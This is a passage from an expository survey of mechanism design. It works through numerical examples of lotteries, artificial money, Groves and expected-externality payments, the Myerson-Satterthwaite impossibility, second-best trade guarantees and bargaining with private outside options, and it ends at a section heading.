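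*Cardinal Bayesian allocation mechanisms without transfers* (Miralles, 2012) studies the division of two objects among people who can receive both, one or neither. Under certain conditions on the distribution of values, the rule with the highest expected total utility combines lotteries, auctions and insurance. With two people, it gives each their preferred object if these differ. If both prefer the same object, each starts with a 1/2 chance of getting it, and they bid parts of that chance for the other object.

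Suppose Ann values a camera at 0.8 and a radio at 0.6, while Ben values the camera at 0.9 and the radio at 0.1. If Ann wins the radio with a bid of 0.2, she gets it for certain and keeps a 0.3 chance of the camera, while Ben has a 0.7 chance. Ann's expected value is 0.84 and Ben's is 0.63. If they had tossed a separate coin for each object, their expected values would have been 0.7 and 0.5.

With more than two people, each starts with a smaller chance of the preferred object and may not have enough probability to bid, so Miralles adds insurance to make the auction feasible. If everyone must receive exactly one object, the auction is impossible, and the best rule uses only people's rankings of the objects.

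No honest rule gives a higher expected total than Miralles's rule, but Arieli and colleagues prove that it is inefficient when compared with all feasible rules, honest or not. As with the theatre ticket in the first section, efficiency requires one set of welfare weights that supports the outcome in every state, where a state is a full list of everybody's values. If Ann values the camera at 0.8 and Ben values it at 0.9, a lottery between them is optimal only if Ann's weight times 0.8 equals Ben's weight times 0.9. In another state, where Ann values the camera at 0.9 and Ben at 0.8, a lottery requires a different ratio of weights.

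Suppose these two states are equally likely. Shifting ten percentage points of the chance of getting the camera to Ben in the first state and to Ann in the second would raise each one's expected utility by 0.005. The original lotteries are still efficient ex post, because within either state any change would make Ann or Ben worse off. But a rule that gave a higher chance of getting the camera to whoever reported the higher value would give both a reason to exaggerate their values.

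The same argument lets Arieli and colleagues extend the limit of n alternatives per lottery, for n parties, to rules that cover several states. Because the weights are the same in every state, the ties needed in different states all restrict them at once. Generically, therefore, an efficient rule satisfies

(alternatives used, summed over all states) < (number of parties) + (number of states).

With two parties, an efficient rule can randomise in at most one state, and only between two alternatives. If the states form a continuum and no single state has positive probability, an efficient rule generically randomises only in a set of states with probability zero.

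Börgers and Postl's first-best rules are an exception, because A and C each give a total utility of 1 whatever the types are. With equal weights, A and C therefore tie, and the rule can randomise freely between them whenever B isn't best. This is why inducing honesty reduces welfare only slightly with equal weights, but much more with unequal ones, which break the tie.

Being off the unconstrained frontier is not a strong objection to Miralles's rule. Always giving Ann both objects is on that frontier and gives nobody a reason to lie, but Ben gets nothing.

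### Accepting waste after the fact

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, go further and argue that parties should sometimes agree in advance to an outcome that both will later want to change. In one of their examples, two people divide food and athletic supplies, and one of them has private information about how much he wants these goods. The following numbers, simpler than theirs, show the problem. Party 1 is keen with probability 1/3 and lukewarm otherwise. The values are for one divisible unit of each good.

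| | Food | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1, if keen | 8 | 6 |
| Party 1, if lukewarm | 1 | 0 |
| Party 2 | 4 | 4 |

The total is highest, averaging 10, if party 1 gets everything when keen and nothing when lukewarm. But then party 1 would always claim to be keen. The best rule that gives party 1 no reason to lie awards it the equipment alone if it reports being keen, and nothing otherwise. A lukewarm party 1 has no use for the equipment, so it gains nothing by lying. The average total under this rule is 8.67.

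After party 1 reports that it is keen, both parties would like to trade. If party 1 swaps all its equipment for 90% of the food, its utility rises from 6 to 7.2 and party 2's rises from 4 to 4.4. But if party 1 expects to be able to make this swap, it will also claim to be keen when it is lukewarm, since it can then trade the useless equipment for food. No rule under which party 1 reports honestly and the parties are always left with nothing to trade has an average total above 8, and giving everything to party 2 already achieves 8.

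Pratt and Zeckhauser show that this conflict is the normal case when the first-best doesn't induce honest reports. What party 1 gets after a keen report has to be good for a keen party 1 but unattractive to a lukewarm one, whereas the lukewarm type's preferences have no bearing on whether the division is efficient after the fact. A division can meet both aims only if both types value extra amounts of the goods in the same proportion at that division. They compare the waste to expensive education that workers buy only to prove their ability, and to the ordeals that welfare applicants go through to show real need.

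Their conclusion holds only if the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate. If they can't, van Damme and Lang's case for ex-post efficiency applies, and Pratt and Zeckhauser agree that renegotiation would destroy the incentives to be honest.

The restaurant problem is easier in this respect. Once the draw has selected A, party 1 has its favourite and party 2 has nothing to offer in return for switching, so the parties could want to renegotiate only before the draw. Pratt and Zeckhauser also suggest that, if money is unacceptable, the parties might use another form of compensation, such as an hour of dishwashing.

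### Artificial money

A group without real money can also create artificial money that is worthless outside the procedure. In *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2020) give every member one unit. Each member faces personal prices for the alternatives and buys the best lottery they can afford. The organisation chooses the alternative, or lottery, that brings in the most revenue. The prices are in equilibrium when all members and the organisation choose the same lottery.

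With t₁ = 0.7 and t₂ = 0.625, as in the running example, these prices work:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1's price | 1.43 | 1 | 0 |
| Party 2's price | 0 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Revenue | 1.43 | 2 | 1.60 |

Party 1's budget covers either B for certain or a 70% chance of A, each worth 0.7 to it. Party 2's budget covers either B for certain or a 62.5% chance of C, which it also values equally. Both parties are therefore content to buy B, and B brings in the most revenue. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that such an equilibrium always exists and is always efficient. There may be several, and one of them always gives the same payoffs as Nash's bargaining solution.

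But whoever sets the prices has to know the parties' utilities. Suppose the organisation asks for them and selects the equilibrium with Nash's payoffs. If party 1 claims that B is worth only 0.4 to it, the result is a 5/6 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of A. This lottery is really worth 0.75 to party 1, compared with the 0.7 it gets by telling the truth. Equal budgets lead to an efficient outcome when preferences are public, but they don't make parties report private preferences truthfully.

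An organiser doesn't need this knowledge if the parties know each other's preferences. In Echenique and Núñez's *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (2026), one party proposes a set of policies. The other either picks a policy from it or proposes a set at least as large, from which the first party must then choose. Suppose the policies are the numbers from 0 to 1, party 1 wants a low number, and party 2 wants a high one. If party 1 offers everything from 0 to 0.4, party 2 will refuse and offer everything from 0.6 to 1, and party 1 will pick 0.6. Party 1 does better by offering everything from 0 to 0.5, from which party 2 picks 0.5. This procedure doesn't solve Börgers and Postl's problem, because their parties don't know each other's types.

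In a large population, no single person's report has much effect on prices, so equal budgets work better. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) studies a programme that distributes several kinds of goods, such as homes in different districts, to many people. One possible mechanism offers everyone a choice between a fixed amount of one good and a fixed amount of another, or, if the goods are homes, between fixed chances of getting one. This mechanism is equivalent to a market in which everyone has the same income. It is incentive compatible and Pareto efficient among all ways of distributing the supply.

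But the programme can't find out who needs the goods most. Someone who values two goods at 10 and 9 makes the same choices as someone who values them at 1 and 0.9. Only the ratio affects behaviour, because neither person can spend money to show how much they value the goods.

Tokarski shows that the ratio can still be useful if it is related to need. Suppose the programme offers one unit of either good, or a bundle with 0.6 of each. A person with values of 10 and 9 prefers the bundle, worth 11.4 to them, while a person with values of 5 and 1 prefers one unit of the first good. The bundle therefore gives more in total to people who are less particular. If these people also tend to be in greater need, as one study of American affordable housing found, the bundle can raise total welfare. A housing programme could offer a shorter waiting list to applicants who agree to accept any suitable home.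 If the neediest people are instead the most particular, as may happen with specialised schools, offering only single goods is often best.

The bundle makes the outcome Pareto inefficient. Someone with values of 10 and 9 and someone with values of 9 and 10 could swap halves of their bundles, leaving each with 1.2 units of their preferred good, worth 12. But if the programme allowed such swaps, the person with values of 5 and 1 would also take the bundle, to trade it for 1.2 units of the first good. Everyone would then choose the bundle, and the programme could no longer use it to give more to those in greater need.

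## Private preferences with money: how side payments make efficient decisions possible

Suppose the two parties in the compromise problem can pay each other, and one unit of utility is worth one unit of money. Their private values for B, t₁ and t₂, are again uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Total utility is highest if they choose B when t₁ + t₂ is above 1 and otherwise toss a coin between their favourites, A and C. With side payments, a rule can achieve this while giving both parties an incentive to report their values truthfully, which no rule could do by adjusting only the probabilities of A, B and C.

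When the parties know each other's preferences, side payments let them compensate whoever loses from an efficient change. When preferences are private, side payments can also give the parties a reason to report them honestly. Without honest reports, nobody can tell when B has the higher total, so the parties may end up with A or C instead.

### Paying each party for its effect on the other

Party 1 has a reason to lie because it ignores how its report affects party 2. One remedy is to pay each party the value that the other gets from the decision. Party 1's own utility plus this payment then equals the total, which the rule maximises if the reports are true. A lie could only make the rule maximise the wrong total. These payments, called Groves payments after Theodore Groves, make honesty each party's best choice whatever the other reports, even if each party also pays a charge that doesn't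 depend on its own report.

But someone has to fund these payments. In the compromise problem, suppose the charge is 1/2, which is what a coin toss is worth to the other party. No money changes hands after a coin toss. If the rule chooses B, party 1 receives t₂ − 1/2 and party 2 receives t₁ − 1/2. Together they receive t₁ + t₂ − 1, which is positive whenever B is the right choice and averages 1/6 over all cases. The parties can't both come out ahead by paying each other, so this money has to come from outside.

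In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, and Kenneth Arrow, separately, showed how to avoid the deficit. They require honesty to be a party's best reply only when the others are honest too, as in the first section's definition of incentive compatibility. Each party can then be paid the expected effect of its report on the others rather than the actual effect.

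Let g₁(r₁) be party 2's average utility from the decision when party 1 reports r₁ and party 2 is honest, and define g₂(r₂) in the same way for party 2's report. The payments are:

- party 1 receives g₁(r₁) − g₂(r₂)
- party 2 receives g₂(r₂) − g₁(r₁)

These payments add up to zero for every pair of reports. If party 2 is honest, party 1's expected payoff is its own expected utility from the decision, plus party 2's, minus the average of g₂. Party 1's report does not affect the last term. The first two terms add up to the expected total utility, which is highest when party 1 is honest, because the rule then chooses the alternative with the highest true total in every case.

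With n parties, each party's gⱼ comes from the other n − 1 in equal shares, so party i receives

gᵢ(rᵢ) − (1/(n − 1))·Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ(rⱼ).

Each gⱼ is added once and subtracted n − 1 times with weight 1/(n − 1), so the payments again sum to zero. Groves payments can't be balanced this way because party 1's payment depends on both reports. If party 2 had to fund that payment, it would have a new reason to lie.

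### The compromise problem with cash

Suppose party 1 reports r and party 2 is honest. The rule chooses B when t₂ is above 1 − r, which has probability r, and party 2's type then averages 1 − r/2. Otherwise party 2 gets a coin toss worth 1/2. So

g(r) = r(1 − r/2) + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r − r²)/2.

The value of g is 1/2 for a report of 0 or 1 and rises to 5/8 for a report of 1/2. Reporting 1 forces B on the other party even if they hardly like it, and reporting 0 blocks B even if they love it. A report in the middle earns the most because it leaves the decision mostly to the other party's type. Since g is between 1/2 and 5/8, neither party pays more than 1/8. With types of 0.7 and 0.625, as in the running example, the parties choose B and party 1 pays about 0.012.

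To check that honesty pays, let party 1's true value for B be v. It gets B with probability r and its favourite with probability (1 − r)/2. It also receives g(r) and expects to pay 7/12, the average of g. Altogether it expects

rv + (1 − r)/2 + (1 + r − r²)/2 − 7/12 = 5/12 + rv − r²/2.

Raising r by a little changes this at the rate v − r, so the best report is r = v.

Side payments make the first-best rule possible because a party can still pay money when B is certain. The rule needs an extra 1/12 from every party. Without money, a party of type 1 couldn't contribute this because it had no chance of its favourite left to give up. With money, it receives 1/2 and pays 7/12 on average, so it contributes the 1/12 in cash.

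### A necktie for Kenneth Arrow

*Incentive-based Decentralization* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1987) describes a live test. While presenting an early version at Stanford, Zeckhauser offered to sell Arrow a colourful necktie, and the audience helped estimate what Arrow might be willing to pay. Zeckhauser would name a price, and Arrow would separately pay him the gain a buyer could expect at that price.

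Suppose the audience thought any value between $0 and $20 was equally likely, and the tie was worth $4 to Zeckhauser. Without the separate payment, he would do best to ask $12, and he would lose the sale if Arrow's value was between $4 and $12. With the payment, he expects $4.80 from asking $12 ($3.20 from the sale and $1.60 from the payment) and $6.40 from asking $4, so his best price is now what the tie is worth to him.

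The method requires that nobody's private information directly affects what an alternative is worth to somebody else. Pratt and Zeckhauser give the example of a polluter that alone knows how much its emissions will harm people downstream on a given day. If the payments depend only on what the polluter reports and does, and its own costs don't vary with the harm, it will report and act the same way whether or not its emissions are harmful that day.

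The simple formula also requires independent types. If party 1's type affects what it believes about party 2, the expected effect of its report depends on its true type as well as on the report. For finitely many types, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that a condition weaker than independence is enough for the existence of efficient, balanced mechanisms that give the parties an incentive to report honestly.

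### Who would take part

The necktie scheme can leave Arrow worse off than if he had not taken part. If the tie is worth $5 to him, he buys it for $4 and also pays $6.40, so he loses $5.40. He breaks even on average over all his possible values, but he knows what the tie is worth to him and can therefore foresee the loss.

The same thing happens in the compromise problem. An honest party with value v expects 5/12 + v²/2. If either party can refuse and insist on a coin toss worth 1/2, it will take part only if v² is at least 1/6, which means v is at least about 0.41. Lower types prefer the coin toss because they rarely get much from B but must still help pay the other party for its report.

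Averaged over all types, the mechanism is worth 7/12 to each party, so both would join before learning their types. The inventors had this setting in mind. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) notes that the original constructions either assumed participation or had the parties decide whether to join before learning their types.

Changing the payments doesn't solve the problem for parties who already know their types. The requirement that parties report honestly determines how fast a party's expected utility rises with its type, so any first-best rule that meets it gives type v exactly v²/2 more than type 0. Expected payments can then differ only by a fixed sum for each party. Type 0 will join only if that sum rises by 1/12, and every other type gets the increase too. For two parties this costs 1/6, which is the average deficit of the Groves payments above.

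### Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that the same obstacle arises in a sale between two people. One person owns an indivisible object and the other may want it. Their values for the object are private, independent and continuously distributed, and the ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes efficient and sometimes not. If utility is quasi-linear and no outsider provides money, no mechanism can be efficient, incentive compatible and individually rational at once.

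*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) outlines the proof. Each trader could misreport their value, so a mechanism that induces honest reports must leave each trader enough profit, called an information rent, that they gain nothing by lying. Under efficient trade, the two traders' rents add up to more than the gains from trade.

For example, let the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c both be uniform between 0 and 1. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v. He could imitate a buyer with a slightly lower value, get the object almost as often, and gain the difference in value whenever he gets it. To prevent this, his expected profit must rise at rate v as his value rises, so it is at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. The seller's expected profit must also average at least 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3, but the gains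 from trade average only 1/6, so the traders are short by at least 1/6.

They can close the gap by giving up the least valuable trades. Suppose they trade only when v exceeds c by more than k. The average gains and rents are then

gains = (1 − k)²(1 + 2k)/6,  rents = (1 − k)³/3.

The gains cover the rents when 1 + 2k ≥ 2(1 − k), or k ≥ 1/4. Under the second-best rule, the two therefore trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

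| Rule | Chance of trade | Average gain | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever v is above c (needs outside money) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Trade when v exceeds c by more than 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 27/32, or 84% |
| Trade at a fixed price of 1/2 if both agree | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |

Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades fail under the second-best rule, but they are the ones with the smallest gains. Splitting the difference, which gave Myerson's seller a reason to lie in the first section, has an equilibrium with the same outcome. The buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and the bid exceeds the ask only when v − c is above 1/4.

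The compromise problem has the same structure as trade between a buyer and a seller, so it gives the same numbers. Moving from a coin toss to B raises the total by t₁ + t₂ − 1, which equals the buyer's value minus the seller's cost if we set v = t₁ and c = 1 − t₂. This is why the parties in the previous section lost 15.6% of the possible gain under the right to insist on a coin toss, and 25% under a simple vote on B.

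For other well-behaved distributions, McAfee derives the second-best rule as trading when

v − c > β·[G(c)/g(c) + (1 − F(v))/f(v)],

where G and g are the cumulative distribution and density of the seller's cost, and F and f are those of the buyer's value. The bracket measures how much rent the mechanism must pay other types for the sake of this trade, relative to how likely the trade is. The number β is just large enough for the gains to cover the rents. In the uniform example, the bracket is 1 − (v − c) and β is 1/3.

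A fixed price is much simpler, since neither trader gains by lying about whether they accept it. McAfee proves that if the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost, any price between the two medians achieves at least half of the first-best gains. He also finds, for exponential distributions, that the share lost to private information is largest when the seller's costs tend to be high, which is also when there is little to gain from trade.

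### How much the second-best can lose

The theorem rules out full efficiency but doesn't put a limit on the loss. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the second-best rule secures at least half of the first-best gains from trade for any independent distributions with finite expected gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Before their proof, researchers knew only that the best guarantee was between 31.7% and 73.6%.

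In the bad cases, the seller's cost has some chance of being at its minimum and the buyer's value has some chance of being at its maximum. Trade between these two extreme types raises enough money to pay for trades in which only one trader is extreme. The best rule gives up all other trades, which in the limit are worth half of the total. More ordinary distributions do better, and Liu and colleagues report a tight guarantee of about 72% when the buyer's distribution has a monotone hazard rate, a regularity condition that the uniform distribution meets.

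*From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (2026) gives a general way to extend such guarantees to markets with many buyers and sellers. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has the most general version so far, which allows each person to have a separate private value or cost for every possible trade. On a rental platform, for example, a guest may value several properties differently, and those values may be correlated. The guarantee of one half still holds as long as values add up across trades, different people's types are independent, and removing a trade from any permitted set leaves a permitted set.

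Nobody has a usable description of the second-best mechanism in such markets, so Bergemann and colleagues use duality, as in the linear programme for testing lotteries, to bound what it achieves. Each choice of weights on the honesty, participation and budget constraints gives an upper limit on what any mechanism satisfying them can achieve, and the lowest of these limits equals the second-best. They prove that every such limit is at least half of the first-best, so the second-best is too.

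### Outside money

A public agency or clearing house might be willing to subsidise efficient trade. In the uniform example, the subsidy averages at least 1/6. Under the basic Groves payments, the buyer pays the seller's cost, the seller receives the buyer's value, and the agency covers the difference, which is as much as 1 if the object is worth nothing to the seller and 1 to the buyer.

Le and colleagues minimize the agency's worst-case loss, while still requiring that honesty be best whatever the others report. They find that the agency can cap its loss at 1/4 without raising the average. Their mechanism adds two charges to the Groves payments. The buyer pays any amount by which the seller's cost is below 1/2, and receives 1/8. The seller pays any amount by which the buyer's value is above 1/2, and also receives 1/8. Each net charge averages zero and does not depend on the payer's own report.

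Suppose the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's cost is 0.2. With the basic payments, the buyer pays 0.2, the seller receives 0.9 and the agency loses 0.7. With the extra charges, the buyer pays 0.375, the seller receives 0.625 and the agency loses 0.25.

No mechanism of this kind can have a lower cap. The charge to each trader can depend only on the other's report, and its average can't be above zero or the least eager type would refuse to join. Suppose the types were correlated, so that a buyer with value z always met a seller with cost 1 − z. Each type would still be uniform, so the average charges would not change, but the gains from trade would average 1/4. The agency's average loss would then be at least 1/4, so its loss must be at least 1/4 for some pair of types. Le and colleagues show that the same reasoning gives the exact lowest cap for other distributions and for larger markets.

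If honesty only has to be each trader's best choice when the others are honest, the agency can do even better by using a version of the expected-externality payments with voluntary participation. This costs it exactly 1/6 every time, because the traders bear all the risk.

With equal numbers of buyers and sellers and uniform types, the average total subsidy approaches 1/4 as the market grows, so the subsidy per trade goes to zero. Even two traders need no subsidy if they commit before learning their types. The agency can then charge each of them an extra fee of up to 1/6, the average gain from trade. At the maximum, these fees total 1/3, and the agency's loss before collecting them never exceeds 1/4, so it has at least 1/12 left over. Le and colleagues prove that this approach allows trade without a deficit whenever the buyer's average value is at least the seller's average cost.

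### Outside information

Knowledge about the parties can replace a subsidy. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) asks how much a mediator has to know. One example is a boundary dispute between two landowners, who can choose among several settlements or leave the dispute unresolved. As before, reporting honestly must be best for each owner whatever the other reports, and neither may end up worse off than with no settlement.

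Suppose the mediator knows that the best settlement has a combined gain of either zero or between $50,000 and $100,000. The mediator can use Groves payments and charge each owner $50,000 if they settle. If the combined gain is $80,000, each owner ends up $30,000 better off, and neither can keep the remaining $20,000. If the gain is $100,000, each owner ends up $50,000 better off and nothing is left over.

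If money may leave the group, the mediator only needs to know that a positive gain lies between half of some figure and the whole of it. If the payments must balance, the mediator has to know the exact gain. Nakamura proves that a less precise version of this information would not be enough in either case. When money may leave the group, the range narrows as more people join. With ten landowners and an upper limit of $100,000, the mediator would have to know that the gain was at least $90,000.

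### Shared ownership

The impossibility also depends on who owns the object at the start. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that people who share ownership can often assign the whole object efficiently, with balanced payments and voluntary participation.

Suppose two partners own shares s and 1 − s of a business, and their values for the whole of it are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The efficient rule gives all of it to the partner with the higher value. Honesty again requires that a partner's expected utility rise by v²/2 as their value goes from 0 to v. If the first partner refuses, they keep a share worth sv to them. The difference between the two is smallest at v = s, where the partner needs a starting sum of at least s²/2. Adding up both partners' starting sums and rents gives

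s²/2 + (1 − s)²/2 + 1/3,

while the business is worth 2/3 on average to whoever gets it. So efficiency is possible when s² + (1 − s)² is at most 2/3, which means that each partner's share is between about 21% and 79%. With equal shares, even the least eager partner can gain 1/24. With a sole owner, the partners are short by 1/6, as in the sale.

A partner with a middling value doesn't know whether they will buy or sell. Overstating their value might get them a better price if they sell, but it might also make them buy at too high a price. This risk reduces the money needed to get them to report their value honestly. A sole owner is always the seller, so they don't face the risk of overpaying.

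With two assets, efficiency also depends on whether they are worth more together than apart. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two people whose private values for each asset and for the pair can all vary separately. If the assets are worth more together and one person owns both, efficiency is impossible, because the sale is then Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem for the bundle. If each person owns one, efficiency can be possible, because each will pay a lot to complete the pair.

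When the assets are substitutes, the results are reversed. A sole owner can sometimes trade efficiently, but two owners with one asset each can't. The result for the sole owner depends partly on people being unable to simply discard assets. For instance, someone who owns two patents that both carry maintenance fees may be better off with only one, and is then easier to persuade to give up the other.

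### Betting on the other party's type

When the parties' types are correlated, a mechanism can remove all information rents by using one party's report to check the other's. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed this in 1988 for auctions with finitely many types, and McAfee and Philip Reny extended the idea to continuous types and to bilateral trade in 1992.

Suppose a buyer is either keen or cool, and the seller's type matches the buyer's 80% of the time. A buyer who claims to be keen must take a bet that pays him $20 if the seller's report matches and costs him $80 if it doesn't. On average, a keen buyer breaks even on this bet, while a cool buyer who claims to be keen loses $60. Larger stakes can outweigh any gain from lying, and a similar bet can deter a keen buyer from claiming to be cool.

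In principle this works with even a slight correlation. But if the types match only 51% of the time, a fair bet pays $49 or costs $51, and a liar loses only $2 on average. The stakes would have to be thirty times as high to deter lying equally well. The traders would need enough money to cover such bets and would have to be completely indifferent to risk, and whoever set the bets would have to know the odds almost exactly.

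In *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, Daske and March (2024) find another source of money for groups of three or more, even when types are independent. The method works if people care about each other's payoffs to a degree that only they know. Suppose each of two people is equally likely to be selfish or to value the other's dollar at half their own. If both report being selfish, each pays $1. If both report being altruistic, each receives $1. If the reports differ, the one who reports being altruistic pays the other $2. When both report honestly, a selfish person gains 50 cents on average. An altruist loses 50 cents on average but values the other's average gain of $1.50 at 75 cents, so both types are willing to pay a small fee to play. A third person can run the game and collect the fee.

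Daske and March scale up such games until everyone finds it worthwhile to participate in the expected-externality mechanism. This requires at least three people, because no balanced game of this kind exists for two.

### When a dollar is worth more to the owner

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that a dollar is worth the same to a trader with the object as to one without it. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption. In their main case, the object is a normal good, meaning people would pay more for it if they were richer.

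In the simplest example, a person with m dollars has utility m without the object and (1 + θ)m with it, where θ is a private type between 0 and 1. A dollar then adds more to the utility of whoever has the object, so it is efficient to give that person all the money as well. The Pareto frontier consists of lotteries between the seller getting everything and the buyer getting everything.

Suppose the seller has $60 and the buyer has $40. They can hold a lottery for the object and the whole $100, with a 60% chance of winning for the seller and 40% for the buyer. If both types are 0.5, the seller's utility without trade is 90, and the lottery is worth the same, 0.6 × 150 = 90. The buyer's expected utility rises from 40 to 60. For all other types too, neither is worse off on average than without trade. Since the odds depend only on how much money each person brought, neither has any reason to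 lie about their type.

In this example, the lottery is efficient whatever the traders' types are, whereas with quasi-linear utility they have to find out who values the object more. Staking all one's money on a draw is an extreme result of the example's utility function, and people who value each extra dollar less than the last may stake only part of their money. Garratt and Pycia prove that efficient trade in normal goods is still possible for every initial division of the money, except possibly one, if private information doesn't affect utility too much.

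In a later version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia (2023) conclude that strong enough risk aversion or wealth effects also make efficient trade possible. They find that two people with realistic levels of risk aversion can trade efficiently even when each knows a lot that the other doesn't.

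## Private outside options: when an efficient agreement cannot respond to them

In the sale and the compromise problem, the parties needed honest reports to find out which decision was efficient. Sometimes they already know, as when a firm and a union are both sure that a settlement is better than a strike, but neither knows how well the other could withstand one. Their private information then matters only for how they divide the gains.

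Van Damme and Lang change one thing in Nash's two-party bargaining problem by making each party's disagreement payoff its private type. Everyone still knows what each agreement is worth to each party, and that disagreement is inefficient. An earlier version of their paper, *Efficiency, durability and ordinality in 2-person bargaining with incomplete information* (2022), opens with two people deciding which of them gets an indivisible dollar. If they can't agree, each gets 25 cents.

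Let the dollar have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0. The utility of 25 cents then depends on a person's attitude to risk. It is 0.25 for a risk-neutral person, but might be 0.45 for a cautious one, who would accept 25 cents in place of a 45% chance of the dollar. If the parties know each other's utilities t₁ and t₂ for 25 cents, Nash's solution gives party 1 the dollar with probability (1 + t₁ − t₂)/2. A cautious party facing a risk-neutral one therefore wins the dollar 60% of the time, because it loses less if they disagree.

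If attitudes to risk are private, a risk-neutral party has a reason to claim to be risk-averse. A fair coin toss is efficient and avoids this problem, since it is worth 0.5 to both types and nobody has to report anything. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's sale, no mechanism that the traders would join is efficient, but here many such mechanisms are, including a coin with slightly different odds. Van Damme and Lang ask whether any of these efficient mechanisms gives a party more when its outside option is better.

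### Independent types

Suppose first that the parties' types are independent. An efficient mechanism never selects disagreement, so a party's outside option doesn't affect how much it values any possible result. A cautious party 1 and a neutral party 1 both want the highest chance of the dollar. They expect the same chance from any report, because they have the same beliefs about party 2. If one report gave a higher chance than another, both types would send it. So in a mechanism where both types report honestly, they must expect the same utility.

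This argument works for any frontier and any number of parties. It also shows how much risk of disagreement a response to outside options would require. If the chance of disagreement is at most ε for all types, two types' expected utilities can differ by at most ε times the difference in their outside options. With a 5% chance of disagreement, the cautious party can expect at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 more than the neutral one.

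### Correlated types and a straight frontier

Correlation between the parties' attitudes to risk might seem to help. Suppose that 90% of the time one party is cautious and the other is neutral, and each is equally likely to be the cautious one. If party 2 is neutral, it has good reason to believe party 1's claim to be cautious, and party 1 knows this.

One possible rule gives a cautious party a 60% chance of the dollar against a neutral one, and tosses a fair coin if both report being neutral. If both report being cautious, party 1 wins with probability z. A neutral party 1 expects 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41 from honesty and 0.9z + 0.1 × 0.6 from lying, so z can be at most 39% if honesty is to be worthwhile. Party 2 wins the dollar whenever party 1 doesn't, so the same calculation for a neutral party 2 requires z to be at least 61%. No z meets both conditions, because lowering one party's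 chance of winning when both report being cautious raises the other's by the same amount.

Van Damme and Lang's main theorem generalises this. If the Pareto frontier is straight and every pair of types is possible, then under any efficient mechanism, all types of a party have the same expected utility.

In the proof, the mechanism is a game in which each party chooses a type to report. Since every pair of types is possible and the mechanism is efficient, no pair of reports leads to disagreement. The payoffs therefore depend only on the reports, and on a straight frontier we can scale the utilities so that they always add up to 1.

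Suppose a mediator draws a pair of types from the known distribution and privately recommends that each party report its type from that pair. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither party can gain by disobeying. This is the same condition as requiring that honest parties have no reason to lie.

A finite two-player game whose payoffs add up to 1 has a value v. Party 1 can guarantee itself an average of v whatever party 2 does, and party 2 can likewise guarantee itself 1 − v. Each type of party 1 must therefore expect at least v from honesty, or it would switch to the strategy that guarantees v. For the same reason, each type of party 2 must expect at least 1 − v. Averaged over types, the two parties' payoffs add up to exactly 1, so no type can get more than its guarantee. Every type of party 1 gets v, and every type of party 2 gets 1 − v.

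*Correlated optimin* (2026) also proves that every correlated equilibrium of such a game gives the players its value. The theorem requires this to hold for each type separately, and Françoise Forges had observed in 1990 that it does.

The outcome can still vary with the reports. If each party is equally likely to be cautious or neutral, independently of the other, a rule could give the dollar to party 1 when the reports match and to party 2 when they differ. Either report then gives a party an even chance of winning. But if the types are correlated so that no type's beliefs about the other party are a weighted combination of the other types' beliefs, the parties' utilities must be the same for every pair of types.

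### Impossible pairs and third parties

The theorem fails if the parties can rule out some pairs of types. Suppose both parties know that exactly one of them is cautious. The mechanism can then give the cautious one a 60% chance of the dollar and select disagreement whenever the reports match. A neutral party who claims to be cautious causes disagreement and gets 25 cents instead of a 40% chance of the dollar, so it tells the truth. The reports match only if someone lies, so honest parties never end in disagreement and the outcome is always efficient.

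If there is even a small chance that both are cautious, the same rule is inefficient, because two honest parties will sometimes end up with 25 cents each. Van Damme and Lang describe this as a lack of continuity. The usual bargaining solutions are efficient and respond to outside options when information is complete, but when it is only almost complete and the frontier is straight, no efficient mechanism responds to outside options.

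The break is smaller in practice than it sounds. If the types match 1% of the time, the rule with the punishment still makes honesty each party's best choice. A cautious party expects about 0.60 and a neutral one about 0.40, and the parties fail to agree only once in a hundred meetings. Van Damme and Lang reply that a slightly inefficient rule is as unsatisfactory as any other inefficient rule, because the parties would renegotiate in the bad cases. So the theorem's practical importance depends on whether the parties can commit not to renegotiate, not on the size of the loss.

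With three people and correlated types, an efficient mechanism can respond to outside options even if every combination is possible. Suppose three people compete for one prize, each with either a low outside option of zero or a high one worth somewhat less than a third of the prize. The combinations have these probabilities:

| Outside options | Probability | Who gets the prize |
|---|---|---|
| All low | 38% | Each with chance 1/3 |
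| All high | 35% | Each with chance 1/3 |
| One high, two low | 9% | One of the two low, by a coin toss |
| One low, two high | 18% | One of the two high, by a coin toss |

An honest person with a high outside option expects a 35.3% chance of the prize, and one with a low outside option expects 31.3%. Lying would lower these chances to 14% and 10% respectively, because a liar usually ends up as the odd one out. The rule can punish the odd one out by dividing the chance that person loses between the two others, whereas with only two parties all of it would have to go to the single opponent.

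### A compromise that bends the frontier

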